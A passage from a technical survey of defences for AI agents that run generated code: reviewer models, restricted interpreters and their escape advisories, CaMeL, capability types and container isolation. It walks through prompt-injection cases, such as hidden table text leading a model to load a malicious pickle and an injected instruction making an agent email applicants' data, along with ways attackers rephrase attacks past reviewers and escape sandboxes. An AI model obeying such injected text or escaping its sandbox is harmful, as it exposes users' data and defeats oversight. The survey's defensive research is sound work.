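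The researchers tested Caper on 682 tasks in which a reasonable-looking request could lead to harm. With no reviewer, 19.7% of the tasks ended in harm. Five reviewers that read only text reduced this to between 14.8% and 18.8%, and Caper reduced it to 6.7%. The choice of agent made an even bigger difference, as a different model with no reviewer caused harm in 52.7% of the tasks. The researchers then built 102 tasks with harmful code hidden inside a tool, and paired each with a safe version that used the same command. Without the record of effects, Caper's reviewing model blocked 61.8% of the safe versions. With the record, it blocked 1.0% of them and stopped the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks.

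One trial run doesn't guarantee how a program will behave next time. Code might detect the sandbox, wait until a later date, or spread the damage over several commands that look harmless, and neither set of tasks included an attacker who used these tactics. Caper also needs a working sandbox of its own, because it identifies harmful commands by running them.

### What small error rates add up to

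If a reviewer misses 1% of harmful actions, and each miss is independent of the others, the chance that it catches all of 200 harmful actions is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. The chance that at least one gets through is therefore about 87%. At the 17% miss rate that Anthropic measured, the chance that at least one of ten harmful actions gets through is 84%.

Real misses are unlikely to be independent, because a reviewer that misjudges one request will probably misjudge a similar one. This makes a clean record more likely than it would be with independent misses, but it also means that failures come in clusters. An attacker who finds wording that works can use it again. Limiting the number of attempts helps, and Claude Code stops relying on the reviewer after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session. With a 1% miss rate and independent tries, the chance of getting a harmful action through in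 three tries is about 3%.

False alarms cause trouble of a different kind. Suppose that 1 command in 10,000 is harmful, and that a reviewer catches 99% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of a million commands:

- 100 are harmful, and the reviewer flags 99 of them.
- 999,900 are harmless, and the reviewer flags 9,999 of them.

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms, about 1%, are real. A person who has to deal with them will soon learn to dismiss them. If 1 command in 100 were harmful, as might happen during an attack, half of the same reviewer's alarms would be real. Anthropic and OpenAI avoid most of this problem by returning a refusal to the agent, which can look for a safer method. A false alarm then usually leads to a retry instead of interrupting a person.

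### Review alongside a sandbox

Reviewers are still useful because a sandbox doesn't check whether the user wanted an action. An agent with a valid login for a shared cluster could delete a colleague's job without exceeding its permissions. Only a check that takes the user's request into account could stop it.

A sandbox reduces the number of decisions a reviewer has to get right. In Trębacz and colleagues' illustration of OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. OpenAI's documentation for the feature, *Auto-review*, stresses that the sandbox keeps the same limits on files and network access whether a person or a model reviews the actions.

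The reviewer was the last check on the 713 approved actions, though, because approval let them leave the sandbox. The failure rates of two safeguards can be multiplied only if both safeguards apply to the same action and fail independently. If a reviewer misses 10% of harmful actions and a sandbox fails to contain 1% of them, about 1 in 1,000 gets past both, but if approval switches the sandbox off, 1 in 10 gets through. Ashkenazi and Tsukerman found that commands on an allowlist usually run outside the sandbox, so most of their command injections also escaped it. They recommend running the agent in a container or virtual machine, where a mistaken approval can't remove the outer boundary. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* also recommends an isolated environment, even with the reviewer on.

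## Interpreters that leave out dangerous operations

A program can't delete a file if its language has no way to delete files. Some developers therefore run generated code in the host's process, without a container, using an interpreter that lacks imports, certain built-in functions or some syntax. Such an interpreter starts almost instantly and needs little setup. These interpreters have a poor security record when developers started with all of Python or JavaScript and removed features, and a better one when they built a small language from scratch.

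### Walking the syntax tree

Python can turn a program's text into a *syntax tree* without running it. The text `price + 2` becomes an addition node with two branches, one for the name `price` and one for the number 2. A restricted interpreter walks through the tree and carries out each node itself. This one supports only fixed values, names and addition:

```python
import ast

def evaluate(node, names):
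    if isinstance(node, ast.Constant):
        return node.value
    if isinstance(node, ast.Name):
        return names[node.id]
    if isinstance(node, ast.BinOp) and isinstance(node.op, ast.Add):
        return evaluate(node.left, names) + evaluate(node.right, names)
    raise ValueError("operation not allowed")

tree = ast.parse("price + 2", mode="eval").body
print(evaluate(tree, {"price": 3}))   # prints 5
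```

1. The interpreter starts at the top of the tree and finds an addition, which it supports, so it evaluates the two branches.
2. The left branch is a name. The interpreter looks it up in a table that the host supplied and finds 3. Python's built-in functions are not in the table.
3. The right branch is the fixed value 2, and the interpreter returns 5.

If the text were `open("notes.txt")`, the top node would be a function call. The interpreter has no rule for calls, so it would stop with an error.

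Hugging Face's *Secure code execution* explains the interpreter in smolagents, the company's library for agents that act by writing Python. The interpreter carries out the program's syntax tree one operation at a time and raises an error for any operation that the developers haven't defined. It refuses imports unless the user has listed them, and it caps the number of operations so that an endless loop stops. To be useful, it also has to support function calls and the dot in an expression like `table.columns`, which fetches one object from another, but both make the interpreter much harder to secure.

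### Why removed functions stay reachable

Taking the name `open` out of the table doesn't remove the function from memory, where other parts of Python still use it. Every Python value links to its type, types link to related types, and a function written in Python links to the variables of its module. Code that starts with a harmless value may be able to follow these links to a dangerous function without using its name.

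Many of the links have names with double underscores at each end, so developers often ban those names. But Python is a large language and has other ways to fetch an object. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1195* (2026) describes an escape from asteval, another restricted Python evaluator, through format strings, which programmers normally use to lay out text. As with a denylist of shell commands, an attacker can get through if the developer misses a single route.

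Permitted libraries cause a separate problem. The interpreter controls only the code it walks through, so when that code calls a library function, ordinary Python runs the function with all the privileges of the process. LlamaIndex's `safe_eval`, a restricted evaluator that Liu and colleagues had already bypassed through a library, had both problems. GitLab's *CVE-2024-3098* (2024), published on 10 April, reported that an attacker could bypass the fix for a flaw from the previous year. Six days later, GitLab's *CVE-2024-3271* (2024) reported that the evaluator checked the model's code for underscores, and that an attacker could run system commands without using one.

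HiddenLayer's *Safe_eval and safe_exec allows for arbitrary code execution* (2024) then examined the nine imports that `safe_eval` allowed. Three were standard Python modules for mathematics and time, and the other six were large outside libraries for data analysis and charts. One of the six was pandas, a library for working with tables. It can read and write any file that the process can, and it can load pickled files, including from a web address.

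LlamaIndex used the evaluator in a feature that answers questions about a table. The feature showed the model the first few rows, asked it for a line of Python, and passed that line to `safe_eval`. Text hidden in a table could lead the model to write a call to pandas' pickle loader. The evaluator would allow the call because pandas was on its allowlist, and the pickled file could then run any code. An allowlist is usually safer than a blocklist, but this one allowed whole libraries, which together contained thousands of functions.

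HiddenLayer rated the flaw 7.8 out of 10. On 6 June 2024, the day of the report, LlamaIndex replied that it exempts its experimental package from CVEs because the risks are already known and the documentation tells users to take precautions. The function's name, which includes the word "safe", doesn't convey those risks well.

### Repeated repairs to smolagents

The smolagents interpreter is more thorough than `safe_eval`, but researchers have escaped from it several times. NVD's *CVE-2025-5120* (2025), published on 27 July, describes an escape from version 1.14.0 in which attackers could combine approved modules and functions to run code on the host. The security company Corgea lists its severity as 9.9, and the vulnerability tracker stack.watch lists it as 10. OSV's *CVE-2025-5120* gives 1.17.0 as the fixed version. On 3 September, JFrog's *JFSA-2025-001434277* (2025) reported an incomplete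 check on double-underscore names in versions before 1.21.0, with a severity of 7.6.

GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Smolagents package* states that this repair was also incomplete and that Hugging Face did not respond to the 2026 report. Snyk's *smolagents@1.26.0* still lists a code injection flaw in the interpreter.

Another advisory, from 18 February 2026, concerns `requests`, a library for contacting web addresses. If a developer permits `requests`, the interpreter doesn't check which addresses the code contacts, so the code may reach internal services that outsiders can't. Miggo's *CVE-2026-2654* attributes this to the sandbox's design rather than a faulty line of code.

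Hugging Face has described the interpreter inconsistently. Its tutorial reports many uses of the interpreter without any observed damage, but calls it "certainly not watertight, as no local python sandbox can really be" and recommends a remote sandbox for anyone who wants to be careful. Hugging Face's *Python code executors*, a reference for version 1.25.0, calls the same interpreter "suitable for running untrusted code". The advisories support the tutorial's warning. However, the tutorial also suggests that an attack would require a tampered model, whereas JFrog found that a prompt injection was enough.

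Running the code elsewhere creates another risk, because the host still has to read the data that comes back. One smolagents flaw with a severity of 10 was in the remote executor, which parsed pickled data without proper checks. The library now uses JSON by default.

### The same pattern in JavaScript

vm2 is a library for running untrusted code in Node.js, a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser. The sandbox and the host share a process, and vm2 tries to keep their objects apart. Semgrep's *New Sandbox Escape Affecting Popular nodejs Sandbox library vm2* recounts how the maintainers discontinued it in 2023 after eight security advisories in a year, seven of them within four months. A contributor, XmiliaH, blamed the architecture, because Node itself intercepts calls from the sandbox. The maintainers later revived vm2 and intend to fix each new bypass, which Semgrep compares to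 a game of whack-a-mole. There were plenty to fix in 2026:

- Version 3.10.3 repaired an escape with a severity of 9.8, and BeyondMachines' *Critical Sandbox Escape in vm2 Library Allows Remote Code Execution* warns that 3.10.1 was not safe.
- Version 3.10.5 repaired another 9.8, which OSV's *CVE-2026-26956* (2026) published on 4 May. It affected only version 25 of Node.
- Version 3.11.0 stopped code from obtaining one of the host's basic objects, a flaw recorded on 13 May in GCVE's *CVE-2026-43997* (2026).
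- Version 3.11.1 repaired a flaw in nested sandboxes, reported on 5 May by Sinha (2026), in *vm2*. Code could create an inner sandbox with looser rules than its own, even if the developer had banned all imports.
- On 17 August, OSV's *GHSA-cfcw-xp6x-25gj* (2026) described one more escape with a severity of 9.8.

n8n, a tool for linking applications into automatic workflows, lets users put small JavaScript expressions in a workflow's settings. It repaired an escape from the expression sandbox in 2025. GCVE's *CVE-2026-1470* (2026) reported a bypass on 27 January 2026, and GitLab's *CVE-2026-25049* (2026) reported further ways out on 4 February. OSV's *GHSA-vpcf-gvg4-6qwr* (2026) followed on 25 February with a severity of 9.9. In yet another case, SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-86076* found that an expression could overwrite the function that was supposed to check it.

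A later flaw was in n8n's default expression engine. Corgea's *n8n* lists the fixed versions as 1.123.64, 2.29.8 and 2.30.1. Administrators who couldn't upgrade could switch to a different engine or restrict n8n to fully trusted users, but neither step fully removed the risk.

Advice to allow only trusted users is reasonable in an emergency, but it removes most of the need for a sandbox. It also doesn't help when a model writes the expressions after reading text from strangers.

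The incomplete fixes are more informative than the number of advisories. In all three projects, developers blocked one way to reach dangerous operations through the language, and somebody soon found another.

### WebAssembly

Browser makers designed WebAssembly, a format for compiled programs, to run code from websites. Each program, or *module*, has its own block of memory and can't read or write outside it. WebAssembly has no instruction for opening a file or a network connection, so a module can do either only by calling functions that the host supplies.

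Developers can compile the whole Python interpreter into a module. Generated code can then follow any links between objects, but every object it reaches is inside the module's memory. WASI, a standard set of host functions, gives the module access to only the folders and settings that the host has chosen.

Network sockets, subprocesses and threads don't work in this version of Python, and libraries with parts written in C need a special build, according to *Comparison to Alternatives* by Pydantic, a company that makes Python tools.

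The host can undo this protection by supplying a function that is too powerful. The mcp-run-python package ran code on servers using Pyodide, a WebAssembly build of Python originally made for the browser. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25905* (2026) reported on 9 February 2026 that the package left the code with access to a bridge into the surrounding JavaScript, through which the code could take over the server. The limits on the module's memory didn't prevent this because the fault was in the bridge.

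smolagents also offers Pyodide, running inside Deno, a JavaScript runtime with its own permission system. Hugging Face describes the isolation as strong. Pydantic rates it as poor for servers because only Deno restricts what the JavaScript can reach, though Pydantic makes a competing product.

### Monty, a small Python for agents

That product is Monty, an interpreter written in Rust. Hopper's *Pydantic Monty* (2026) covered its release in February 2026. Monty's developers started with an interpreter that had no access to the host and added only the parts of Python they thought a model would need. Pydantic's *Security Model* explains that the interpreter can't open files itself, so when code tries to open one, it pauses, passes a description of the request to the host program, and continues when the host replies. Code can read the clock and get random numbers by default, but it can't reach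 files, settings or the network unless the developer using Monty provides them.

Monty even includes `eval` and `exec`. The code they run is subject to the same limits as the rest of the program, so there is no need to remove them.

Pydantic's *Limitations* lists many gaps in the language. Code can't install packages, define its own exceptions, or use common features such as `yield` and `del`. Pydantic left out modules for networking and subprocesses on purpose, while others, such as `enum`, are unfinished. For *pydantic-monty investigation*, Willison (2026) had Claude Code examine a release from May. He reported that unsupported features generally produced clear errors, which a model can respond to by rewriting its code.

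Pydantic measured how long each option took to start and return the answer to 1 + 1, and then to run ten more commands. It took most of the measurements on a laptop in September 2026.

| Environment | New sandbox | With ten commands | Python available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monty, with a process ready | 0.8 ms | 1.2 ms | A subset |
| Python in WebAssembly, compiled in advance | 16 ms | 200 ms | Almost all |
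| Docker container | 195 ms | 900 ms | All |
| Daytona, a hosted service | 1,500 ms | 1,900 ms | All |
| Pyodide in Deno | 2,700 ms | 2,700 ms | All |

The second column of times favours Monty because it keeps its variables between commands, while the others had to rerun the earlier commands each time. Most of the start-up times for the other environments also come from a single run. A model often takes seconds to write a program, so the user of one agent would hardly notice the fifth of a second a container takes to start. The difference matters more to a company that starts thousands of sandboxes.

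### How Monty failed

Leaving an operation out of the language helps only if the interpreter works correctly. Pydantic invited the public to break out of Monty and read a secret, and somebody succeeded in less than 48 hours. Pydantic reported that the contest drew almost 1.5 million requests from about 650 internet addresses.

Rust prevents most memory errors, but Monty contained a few sections where the developers had turned off some of Rust's checks. Those sections relied on the *garbage collector*, the part of the interpreter that frees unused memory. The collector could wrongly free a list while a program was sorting it, and an attacker could put other data in its place. This let the winner, Owen Kwan, run code outside the Python subset. Pydantic paid $5,000 and fixed the flaw in version 0.0.16.

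A second round began at the end of May. Pydantic's *Hack Monty Round 3 & Round 2 results* reports that nobody escaped and announces a third round for August, with a bounty of up to $20,000. That result is encouraging, but an escape from a widely used sandbox could be worth much more to a criminal than the prize.

Pydantic also moved Monty out of the host's process. Version 1.7.0, which Pydantic (2026) released on 24 November and marks as stable, always runs code in separate worker processes, so a crash now ends only the worker. Workers start without the host's environment variables, where many applications keep their credentials. They still run under the application's account, so code that escapes Monty could reach that account's files. By default, a worker may serve 1,000 sessions before Monty replaces it, and an attacker who compromises a worker could see its later sessions. Pydantic recommends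 a new worker for every session when users don't trust one another.

### When a restricted interpreter is enough

Removing dangerous operations from a full language can stop ordinary mistakes, such as an import the user never intended. It is a poor choice for code that a stranger may have influenced, because the code runs inside the host program's process, which often holds the credentials an attacker wants.

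A small interpreter such as Monty suits short scripts that call a few tools and combine the results. In October 2026, Pydantic compared agents that called tools one at a time with agents that wrote code for Monty, in 5,276 runs with eight models. Pydantic's *Agent Sandboxes* reports that seven models did better on long tasks when they wrote code, and the eighth scored 100% either way. Pydantic didn't compare Monty with full Python, so the results don't show how much Monty's missing features lower agents' scores.

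The tools need as much care as the interpreter, because they still run with the application's full privileges. NCC Group, a security consultancy, recommends restricting generated Python to tool calls, logic, mathematics and text. It also recommends writing specific, limited tools for databases and the internet.

Code from customers who don't trust one another should run at least in separate processes, and preferably on a machine that holds none of the application's credentials. Pydantic offers a hosted version of Monty for this purpose, with 50 milliseconds of processor time per run and 20 MiB of memory per session on its standard plans. Coding agents also install packages, run build tools and work with real files, and Pydantic recommends a container or a virtual machine for them instead.

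## Giving generated code only the access it is handed

Code in Monty can reach only what the developer passes to it. The usual guide for choosing what to pass is *least privilege*, a principle that Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975. It says that each program should have only the access its task requires. For example, an agent that summarises a spreadsheet needs to read only that file.

A *capability* is a handle that both names a resource and grants the right to use it, so a developer can hand over access one item at a time. Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, credit the idea to Dennis and Van Horn, who in 1966 described unforgeable tokens for accessing resources. Miller's 2006 dissertation, *Robust Composition*, refined the idea into a model in which a program can use an object only if it holds a reference to that object.

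### The confused deputy

Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), explains the need for capabilities with a story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a shared compiler and name a file for its debugging output. Tymshare had given the compiler permission to write to a system folder so that it could record statistics there, but the folder also held the company's billing records. One customer named the billing file for debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the records.

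The customer couldn't have written to that file directly, but the compiler could. It had some permissions from the customer and others from Tymshare, and no way to specify which it was using when it opened a file. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy. Checking for the name of the billing file would have left every other sensitive file in the folder exposed. Tymshare added a way for programs to switch between the two sets of permissions, but some programs needed more than two. By the end, the rule for opening a file contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

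With capabilities, the compiler would hold a handle for the statistics file, and the customer would supply another for the debugging output. A customer without a handle for the billing file could not direct the debugging output there.

An agent can become a confused deputy in much the same way. It acts with its user's credentials, but a stranger's email or web page may influence how it uses them.

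### Handles instead of names

These two Python functions count the lines in a file:

```python
def count_from_name(path):
    return len(open(path).readlines())

def count_from_handle(file):
    return len(file.readlines())
```

`count_from_name` must be able to open files, and it opens whichever file the path names. If the path comes from a stranger's text, it could lead to a file of passwords. `count_from_handle` doesn't need to open anything, because its caller has already chosen and opened the file.

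Ordinary Python doesn't enforce this restriction, since `count_from_handle` can still call `open`. Handles protect the host only when the code has no other route to the same resources. A restricted interpreter can remove the other routes, and operating systems have a similar mechanism. When a Unix program opens a file, it receives a number called a file descriptor. Another process can't get access by guessing the number. It must inherit the descriptor or receive it from a process that has it. UT Austin's lecture slides *The Confused Deputy* apply this to Hardy's compiler with a small launcher that opens the debugging file and passes only the descriptor.

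In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk proved that capabilities and ordinary access control are fundamentally different. They also formally defined freedom from confused-deputy attacks and related it to whether untrusted data can influence things it shouldn't. Handles alone don't prevent this influence, because a program with handles for two files can still write to the wrong one if untrusted text determines which it uses.

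### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), restricts an agent's actions and also tracks its data. It develops an earlier proposal by Willison to split the agent between two models, so that the one in charge of the tools never reads untrusted text. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, and *ToolFence* (2026), which compares defences for agents, describe the process:

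1. A planning model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, and writes a program in a language based on Python. At this point it hasn't seen any emails, files or web pages.
2. A custom interpreter runs the program. When a tool returns something, the interpreter stores it in a variable without showing it to the planning model.
3. If the program needs a fact from a piece of text, the interpreter gives the text to a reading model. This model has no tools and can only return a value, such as a date.
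4. The interpreter labels each value with its source. A value computed from others inherits their labels.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels on the inputs against a security policy, and refuses the call if the policy forbids it.

CaMeL's developers call these labels capabilities. They differ from Hardy's handles in that they restrict where a piece of data may go.

Suppose a user writes, "Send Marta the budget. Her address is in the meeting notes." The planning model might produce this:

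```python
notes = read_file("meeting-notes.txt")
address = ask_reader("What is Marta's email address?", notes)
budget = read_file("budget.xlsx")
send_email(to=address, attachment=budget)
```

An attacker who can edit the notes might add an instruction to email every file in the folder to an outside address. The instruction would have no effect, because the planning model never reads the notes and the reading model can't send email.

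The attacker could instead replace Marta's address with their own. The program would then run as written and send the budget to the attacker. To prevent this, CaMeL needs a policy, such as one that allows private files to be sent only to people who already have permission to read them. The interpreter tracks that `address` came from the notes and `budget` from a private file, so it can stop the email.

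A stricter policy might reject any recipient whose address came from an untrusted document. It would also block the email when the notes are genuine, because the label records only the address's source, not whether it is correct. The user would then have to type the address or approve an exception.

### Fewer attacks, and fewer finished tasks

Researchers usually test such defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated banking, travel, Slack and office software. It hides instructions for 35 attacker goals in the data the tools return. Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted the benchmark for teams of agents, in which an orchestrator assigns work to specialists. They ran 949 attacks on each of five models, with and without CaMeL on every agent, and left CaMeL's policies empty to measure the effect of the separation alone.

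| Model | Successful attacks without CaMeL | With CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Few of AgentDojo's attacks succeeded against the newest models even without CaMeL, but those attacks use fixed wording, and a real attacker can try again. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a model to rewrite each attack over six rounds, based only on the record of which versions had worked. The PIGuard filter, which had blocked every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini, let through 28.0% of the rewritten ones. CaMeL was the most effective of the ten defences tested, but it also caused the largest drop in ordinary tasks completed on four of the five models.

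Many tasks fail because the planning model has to write the whole program before it sees any data. If a CaMeL agent opens a file and finds that it needs another one, it can open the second file only if its program allowed for that, whereas an ordinary agent can just open it. On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark about managing industrial equipment, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average. The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, so better planning seems to help. Developers also had to document the format of every tool's output in advance. *ToolFence* found CaMeL much slower than simple filters.

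In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) measured how much policies hinder agents by running CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with two models. When not under attack, the agents completed the task in 66 of 96 attempts with the policies off, but only 36 of 96 with them on. With the policies off, 5 of 622 attacks succeeded, compared with none of 588 with them on. Most of the protection on this benchmark therefore came from separating the models. In about two-thirds of the combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed a tool that a program for the user's task would never call.

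### What the guarantee excludes

CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text can't add new actions to the program if the interpreter works correctly. The text can still affect which branch of the program runs and cause the reading model to return a false answer. A policy might stop that answer from reaching a payment tool, but the user could still get a false summary.

The guarantee is weakest when the user asks the agent to do whatever a document says. In one AgentDojo task, the user tells the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. In Garby and colleagues' tests without policies, the planning model wrote a loop that read each instruction in the file and called the matching tool. This loop was in effect an interpreter, so an attacker's text could again become actions. In another task, the user asks the agent to make a payment described in a file, and an attacker who replaces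 the file can choose the payment. CaMeL's developers say it is not meant to stop this attack.

Requests that leave the choice of action to outside text are risky for agents in general. Ma and colleagues found that AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against undefended GPT-4o-mini agents 87.5% of the time on these requests, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% on two more specific kinds.

Garby and colleagues also found faults in the tracking itself. Suppose a program sets a variable to "rich" and changes it to "poor" only if the bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the variable doesn't change, so the interpreter never labels it as secret, even though it reveals that the balance is high. CaMeL also retries failed programs in a loop outside the interpreter, where nothing tracks the data. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret, and repeated attempts can reveal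 the rest.

Teams of agents lose the guarantee in a different way. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked an orchestrator to send a summary of job applicants to a coworker on Slack. A database agent fetched the records, and the orchestrator's program put them into a written request to a notification agent. An instruction hidden in the database had no effect on the database agent or the orchestrator. But the notification agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, and its planning model added an email sending the applicants' details to an outsider.

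Every attack that got past CaMeL in their benchmark worked like this. The researchers then modified the interpreter so that agents pass instructions and data separately, and an instruction can't contain anything that came from a tool. No attacks succeeded after that, but the score on AssetOpsBench fell by a further 3.2 points.

### Allowing exceptions

Somebody has to write the policies, and a policy strict enough to stop every attack may also block much of the agent's work. TypeGuard, a 2026 system that checks generated Haskell code, had a similar problem on AgentDojo's Slack tasks. Garby and colleagues report that it completed 15 of 21 tasks without policies and 8 with them, while CaMeL completed 7 with policies. TypeGuard's developers say many of these tasks require sending data where no secure policy would allow, and they suggest asking the user. Asking is reasonable for an occasional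 payment, but frequent requests would cause the same approval fatigue as in Claude Code.

Garby and colleagues proposed *endorsement*, in which the program marks a piece of untrusted data as acceptable for a sensitive use. The planning model decides on endorsements before it sees any outside data, so an injected instruction can't cause one. They built this into a small programming language, LLMbda, and used the proof checker Lean to verify that its interpreter tracks data correctly. Their agent runs its retry loop inside the language and does trial runs on made-up data before it uses the real tools.

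With GPT-5.2, the agent completed 36 of 48 attempts at the banking tasks with its checks on, while CaMeL with policies completed 18. Across three models, 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded, and in both the attacker had replaced a file of payment instructions that the user had told the agent to follow. A planning model that endorses too much would remove the protection. The tests covered only banking and used a subset of CaMeL's policies.

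### Keeping credentials outside the sandbox

Other developers give generated code a short list of functions and don't track where its data came from. *Code Mode*, by Varda and Pai, describes Cloudflare's version for tools that use the Model Context Protocol. Cloudflare's software turns the tool descriptions into TypeScript functions, and the model writes a program that calls them. The program runs without internet access in an isolate, a lightweight JavaScript environment that starts in milliseconds.

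When the program calls a function, the request goes to a supervisor outside the isolate. The supervisor holds the access keys, adds the right one, and forwards the request to the tool. The functions are capabilities in Hardy's sense, because each one identifies a service and gives its holder permission to use it. Varda and Pai prefer this to filtering network traffic. With a filter, it may be hard to determine which requests an approved service needs, and the model has to predict what will be blocked, whereas a function is either available or not.

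They add that the model can't possibly write code that leaks a key, which is true as long as none of the functions returns one. This protects the key from being copied, but while the program is running, it can still do anything the functions allow.

Anthropic's design presents each tool as a file of code, which the model reads only when it needs that tool. The harness can replace names and email addresses in sensitive records with placeholders before the model sees them, then restore the real values when the program passes the data to another tool. Anthropic suggests developers could also use this step to enforce rules about where data may go. Willison thought the design was sensible but noted that Anthropic had released no code for it.

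*Code mode for MCP server portals* (2026) reports that Cloudflare's version is now on by default in all of the company's portals, which connect agents to several tool servers at once.

### Broad functions and harmful combinations

A short list of functions limits a program only if each function is narrow. A function that runs any database query gives the program the whole database, however well the supervisor guards the password. Cloudflare also offers a Code Mode server for its entire programming interface, which Carey announced in a later post, also titled *Code Mode*. In a company broadcast, again titled *Code Mode*, Tomé and Curry say the interface has more than 2,500 operations, which a model can reach through two tools. This is convenient for someone who manages many websites, but the number of tools is almost no guide to what the agent can do. The limits therefore have to come from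 the permissions on the user's account.

Even narrow functions can do harm in combination. Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution*, built a tool server for a database of people and the doors they could open. They tried four attacks on agents that used GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. In each attack, the attacker controlled some part of the server. In one, a tool returned an error message containing a hidden instruction. The harness passed the error to the model so that it could correct its program, and the new program created an administrator account with access to every door. Each function did what it was designed to do, and the code never left its sandbox.

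Another attack needed no hidden instruction. A tool that looked up passkeys returned the wrong person's passkey, and the program used it to produce a list of doors for that person. A reviewer reading the code would have found nothing wrong. Felendler and colleagues report that both attacks worked on agents that write code but not on agents that call tools one at a time.

The researchers recommend checking programs before they run, isolating them, and having a separate model examine tool descriptions, results and error messages for hidden instructions. These measures blocked all four attacks, but the researchers didn't test them against attackers who knew about the defences and tried to get around them.

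### Types that track capabilities

Odersky and colleagues try to rule out some harmful combinations before the program starts. In their system, TACIT, agents write Scala 3, a language whose compiler checks the type of every value. An experimental feature called capture checking adds a record of which capabilities each value can use. TACIT also puts secret data in a wrapper:

```scala
val secret = readClassified("salaries.txt")
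secret.map(text => text.length)                    // accepted
secret.map(text => { report.write(text); text })   // rejected
```

The wrapper's `map` method applies a function to the secret, but accepts only functions that use no capabilities, such as one that counts characters. A function that writes to `report` uses a file handle, which is a capability, so the compiler rejects the program and none of it runs. The character count stays in a wrapper too, and if the program prints it, the user sees the number while the agent sees a row of asterisks. To summarise a secret document, the program sends it to a separate model that the user trusts, and the summary comes back in a wrapper.

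File handles also expire. A program requests a folder and receives a handle that it can use only within a marked block of code. The compiler rejects any attempt to save the handle for use after the block ends.

The researchers tested TACIT on a software project with a folder of secrets, using 120 trials with prompt injections and 11 in which the user asked for the secrets directly. With the wrapper, neither Claude Sonnet 4.6 nor MiniMax M2.5 leaked anything. Without it, Claude leaked secrets in 2 of the 131 trials and MiniMax in 11. The perfect score is less impressive than it looks because the test closely matches what the wrapper was designed to prevent, but it shows that the protection worked whichever of the two models wrote the code.

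Writing Scala had little effect on the models' performance in most other work. Three models did slightly better on customer-service tasks than with ordinary tool calls, and the one model tested on software repairs scored 41.7%, down from 43.3%. Odersky and colleagues describe TACIT's task success on AgentDojo as comparable to CaMeL's published results. That is generous for one of their two models, OpenAI's o4-mini-high, which completed 52.9% of the office tasks with TACIT and 81.4% with CaMeL.

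Developers must still decide which data is secret and write a typed version of every tool. Odersky and colleagues say that the shared code is about 1,000 lines, written once, and that each new set of tools in their customer-service tests needed a few hundred more. Agents can help write these, with a person reviewing the result. The researchers also argue that a sandbox can't replace the types. An agent may have permission both to read a private file and to contact a model in the cloud. The leak happens when data passes from the file to the model, without crossing the sandbox's boundary.

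The types can't replace a sandbox either. If a program has permission to start an outside command, such as a build tool, the compiler can't check what that command does. TACIT can only compare the command's name with an allowlist, so the researchers recommend running security-critical systems in a sandbox as well.

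## Containers, virtual machines and measured escapes

An agent that installs packages and runs build tools needs a complete operating system, so its sandbox has to limit programs the developer has never seen. Containers and virtual machines do this by controlling system calls, the requests that programs send to the kernel. The strength of this protection depends largely on which kernel handles them.

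Suppose a script tries to open `/home/ana/passwords.txt`, a file on the host. Without a sandbox, the kernel grants the request if the script's account has permission to read the file. Each kind of sandbox intervenes at a different point.

### Namespaces and privilege flags

A container changes what the names in a request refer to. Linux can give a group of processes its own *namespaces*, which are separate views of the machine's files, processes and network connections. When the script tries to open Ana's passwords, the kernel searches the container's file tree, finds no such folder, and returns an error. A related feature, control groups, caps the container's memory and processor time.

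Many containers run their code as root, the administrator account, which can override most ordinary permission checks. Linux divides root's powers into about 40 flags called capabilities, which are different from the handles Hardy called by that name. One of these flags lets a process load new code into the kernel. Docker, the best-known container software, gives a container's root account 14 of the flags by default. An operator can add others, and Docker's "privileged" mode turns them all on, which removes most of the protection.

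Code in a container runs at close to normal speed because the host's kernel runs it like any other process. Sharing the host's kernel is also the main weakness of containers. A flaw in any kernel code that the container can reach may give an attacker the kernel's powers, including control of every namespace.

AI agents are getting better at exploiting such flaws. In *Patch-to-PoC* (2026), agents reproduced more than half of 100 known exploitable flaws in the Linux kernel. They had the most trouble with flaws that depend on the timing of several operations or on when the kernel frees memory. Reproducing a flaw is a large part of the work of escaping from a container, though not all of it. Operators may therefore have less time to install a patch before somebody has a working attack.

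### System-call filters and Landlock

Linux has more than 300 system calls, and most programs need only some of them. A feature called *seccomp* lets a process install a filter that the kernel runs before each call. The filter receives the call's number and its raw arguments, then allows the call, returns an error or ends the process. Docker's default filter blocks about 44 calls, so code in the container can't reach kernel flaws that only those calls expose.

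A seccomp filter can't distinguish Ana's password file from any other file, because it receives only the memory address of the file's name, not the name itself. *Landlock*, added to Linux in 2021, can restrict access to particular files. A process gives the kernel a list of folders it may use, and the kernel applies the list after identifying the requested file. If the folder with Ana's passwords isn't on the list, the script's request fails even if no namespace hides the file. A process can't later loosen its seccomp filter or its Landlock rules, and any program it starts inherits both.

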